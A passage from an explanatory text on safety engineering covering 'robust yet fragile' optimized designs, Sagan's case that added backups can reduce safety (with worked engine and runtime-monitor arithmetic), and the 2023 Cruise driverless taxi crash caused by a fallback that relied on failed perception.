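Every protection described so far covers dangers that its designers thought of. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle argued that systems designed this way tend to be "robust yet fragile", meaning that they resist the disturbances their designers planned for but are very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

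The main example is a model forest on a grid. A spark burns the tree it lands on and every tree connected to it, and the designer chooses where to leave gaps as firebreaks. If sparks usually land in one corner, the best design puts many firebreaks there and few elsewhere. The forest can then be dense and lose few trees on average. But if sparks start landing in another corner, one spark can burn a huge area.

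A simplified version of their later mathematics shows the tradeoff. Suppose the loss from each event is 1/r, where r is the amount of protection against it, and the designer has 11 units of protection to divide. Jamming occurs 100 times a year and icing once. Dividing protection in proportion to the square roots of the frequencies minimizes the average loss, which means giving 10 units to jamming and 1 to icing.

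| Protection (jamming, icing) | Yearly loss as planned | Yearly loss if icing also occurs 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 1 | 11 | 110 |
| 8 and 3 | 12.8 | 45.8 |
| 5.5 and 5.5 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

The design predicted to perform best does worst when the forecast is wrong. The forecast can be wrong simply because the owner sends the drones to a colder country.

The middle row suggests that giving up some average performance, here a 17% increase in losses, can remove more than half of the damage from a bad forecast. In *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002), Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer found a similar tradeoff in the forest model itself. A designer who is averse to large losses can avoid most of the very large fires with little loss of average yield. Fragility of this kind therefore comes partly from what the designer chose to optimize. But their remedy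 still requires a list of possible events, and a drone can encounter one that nobody listed.

### The case against another backup

A natural response to an uncertain danger is to add another backup. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this can make a system less safe. He was writing about guards at nuclear plants, but his three reasons also apply to drones:

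- An added part can cause a failure that disables the others.
- People may neglect a task because they expect somebody else to do it.
- People may take more risks because they feel protected.

Aircraft engines illustrate the first reason. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, and 1% of failures are explosions that destroy the aircraft. Otherwise, the aircraft can fly on any one working engine. With a single engine, it crashes on 1,000 flights per million. A second engine cuts this to about 21. A third raises it to about 30, because it adds 10 explosions per million flights and prevents only the roughly one crash per million caused by losing both of the other engines.

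The same calculation applies to a runtime monitor:

losses = dangerous commands × share the monitor fails to stop + false activations × share that cause a crash

Suppose the main controller gives a dangerous command on 1% of flights, and the monitor fails to stop one in 1,000 of them. The monitor also activates falsely on one flight in 1,000, and 1% of those activations cause a crash. The monitor then reduces losses from 10,000 per million flights to 20, so it is clearly worth having, but its false activations cause half of the remaining losses. If the controller improved to one dangerous command per million flights, the same monitor would raise losses from one per million to about ten. The two 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic rule activated falsely, show that the danger from false activations is real.

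Sagan's second reason applies to adding a second operator. Uber put two people in its test cars again after the Tempe crash, and each might leave the watching to the other. Giving them different jobs, such as having one watch the road while the other handles the tablet, reduces this risk. His third reason matches the worry that F-16 pilots will use the arrows to fly lower. Flying lower may help a pilot avoid a missile, but a problem arises when commanders count on the full safety benefit after crews have given up some of it by flying more aggressively.

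Backups can still be worth adding. In the engine example, the second engine prevented almost 98% of the crashes, and only the third did harm. Sagan's argument is strongest against adding another backup of the same kind when the existing ones already cover most independent failures. It is weaker against a first backup, or one that works differently from the rest. A designer can also reduce the harm from false activations by choosing a gentle backup action, such as slowing down.

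### The Cruise crash

Even a gentle action can do serious harm in the wrong circumstances. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

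Pulling over was a fallback, since moving out of traffic after a minor collision usually makes another crash less likely. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the software had classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over when it could. An investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her after the impact.

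The fallback therefore depended on the same perception that had just failed. It had no separate way to check the most important assumption, that nobody was under the car. A remote assistant could not have been a reliable safeguard either, because the car began to move before anyone had time to understand what had happened.

Software that kept a record of earlier detections might have been enough. The car's software had detected a pedestrian in front of the car before the impact and then lost track of her, so the safe assumption was that she might be underneath. The Uber car in Tempe had similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. A sensor under the car would be a more independent check, but dirt or a plastic bag could trigger it and leave the car blocking the road.

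Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after more kinds of collision. This is safer for someone trapped underneath, but it leaves more cars stopped in traffic, where another vehicle could hit them or they could block an ambulance. Staying still should be the default when the car may have hit a person, because moving can turn an injury into a death. After a scrape with a parked van on a fast road, pulling over may be better.

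Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would take a very long time to reveal such a fault. Engineers could have looked for it through a hazard analysis of the "pull over" command, then tested for it by placing a dummy under a stopped car.
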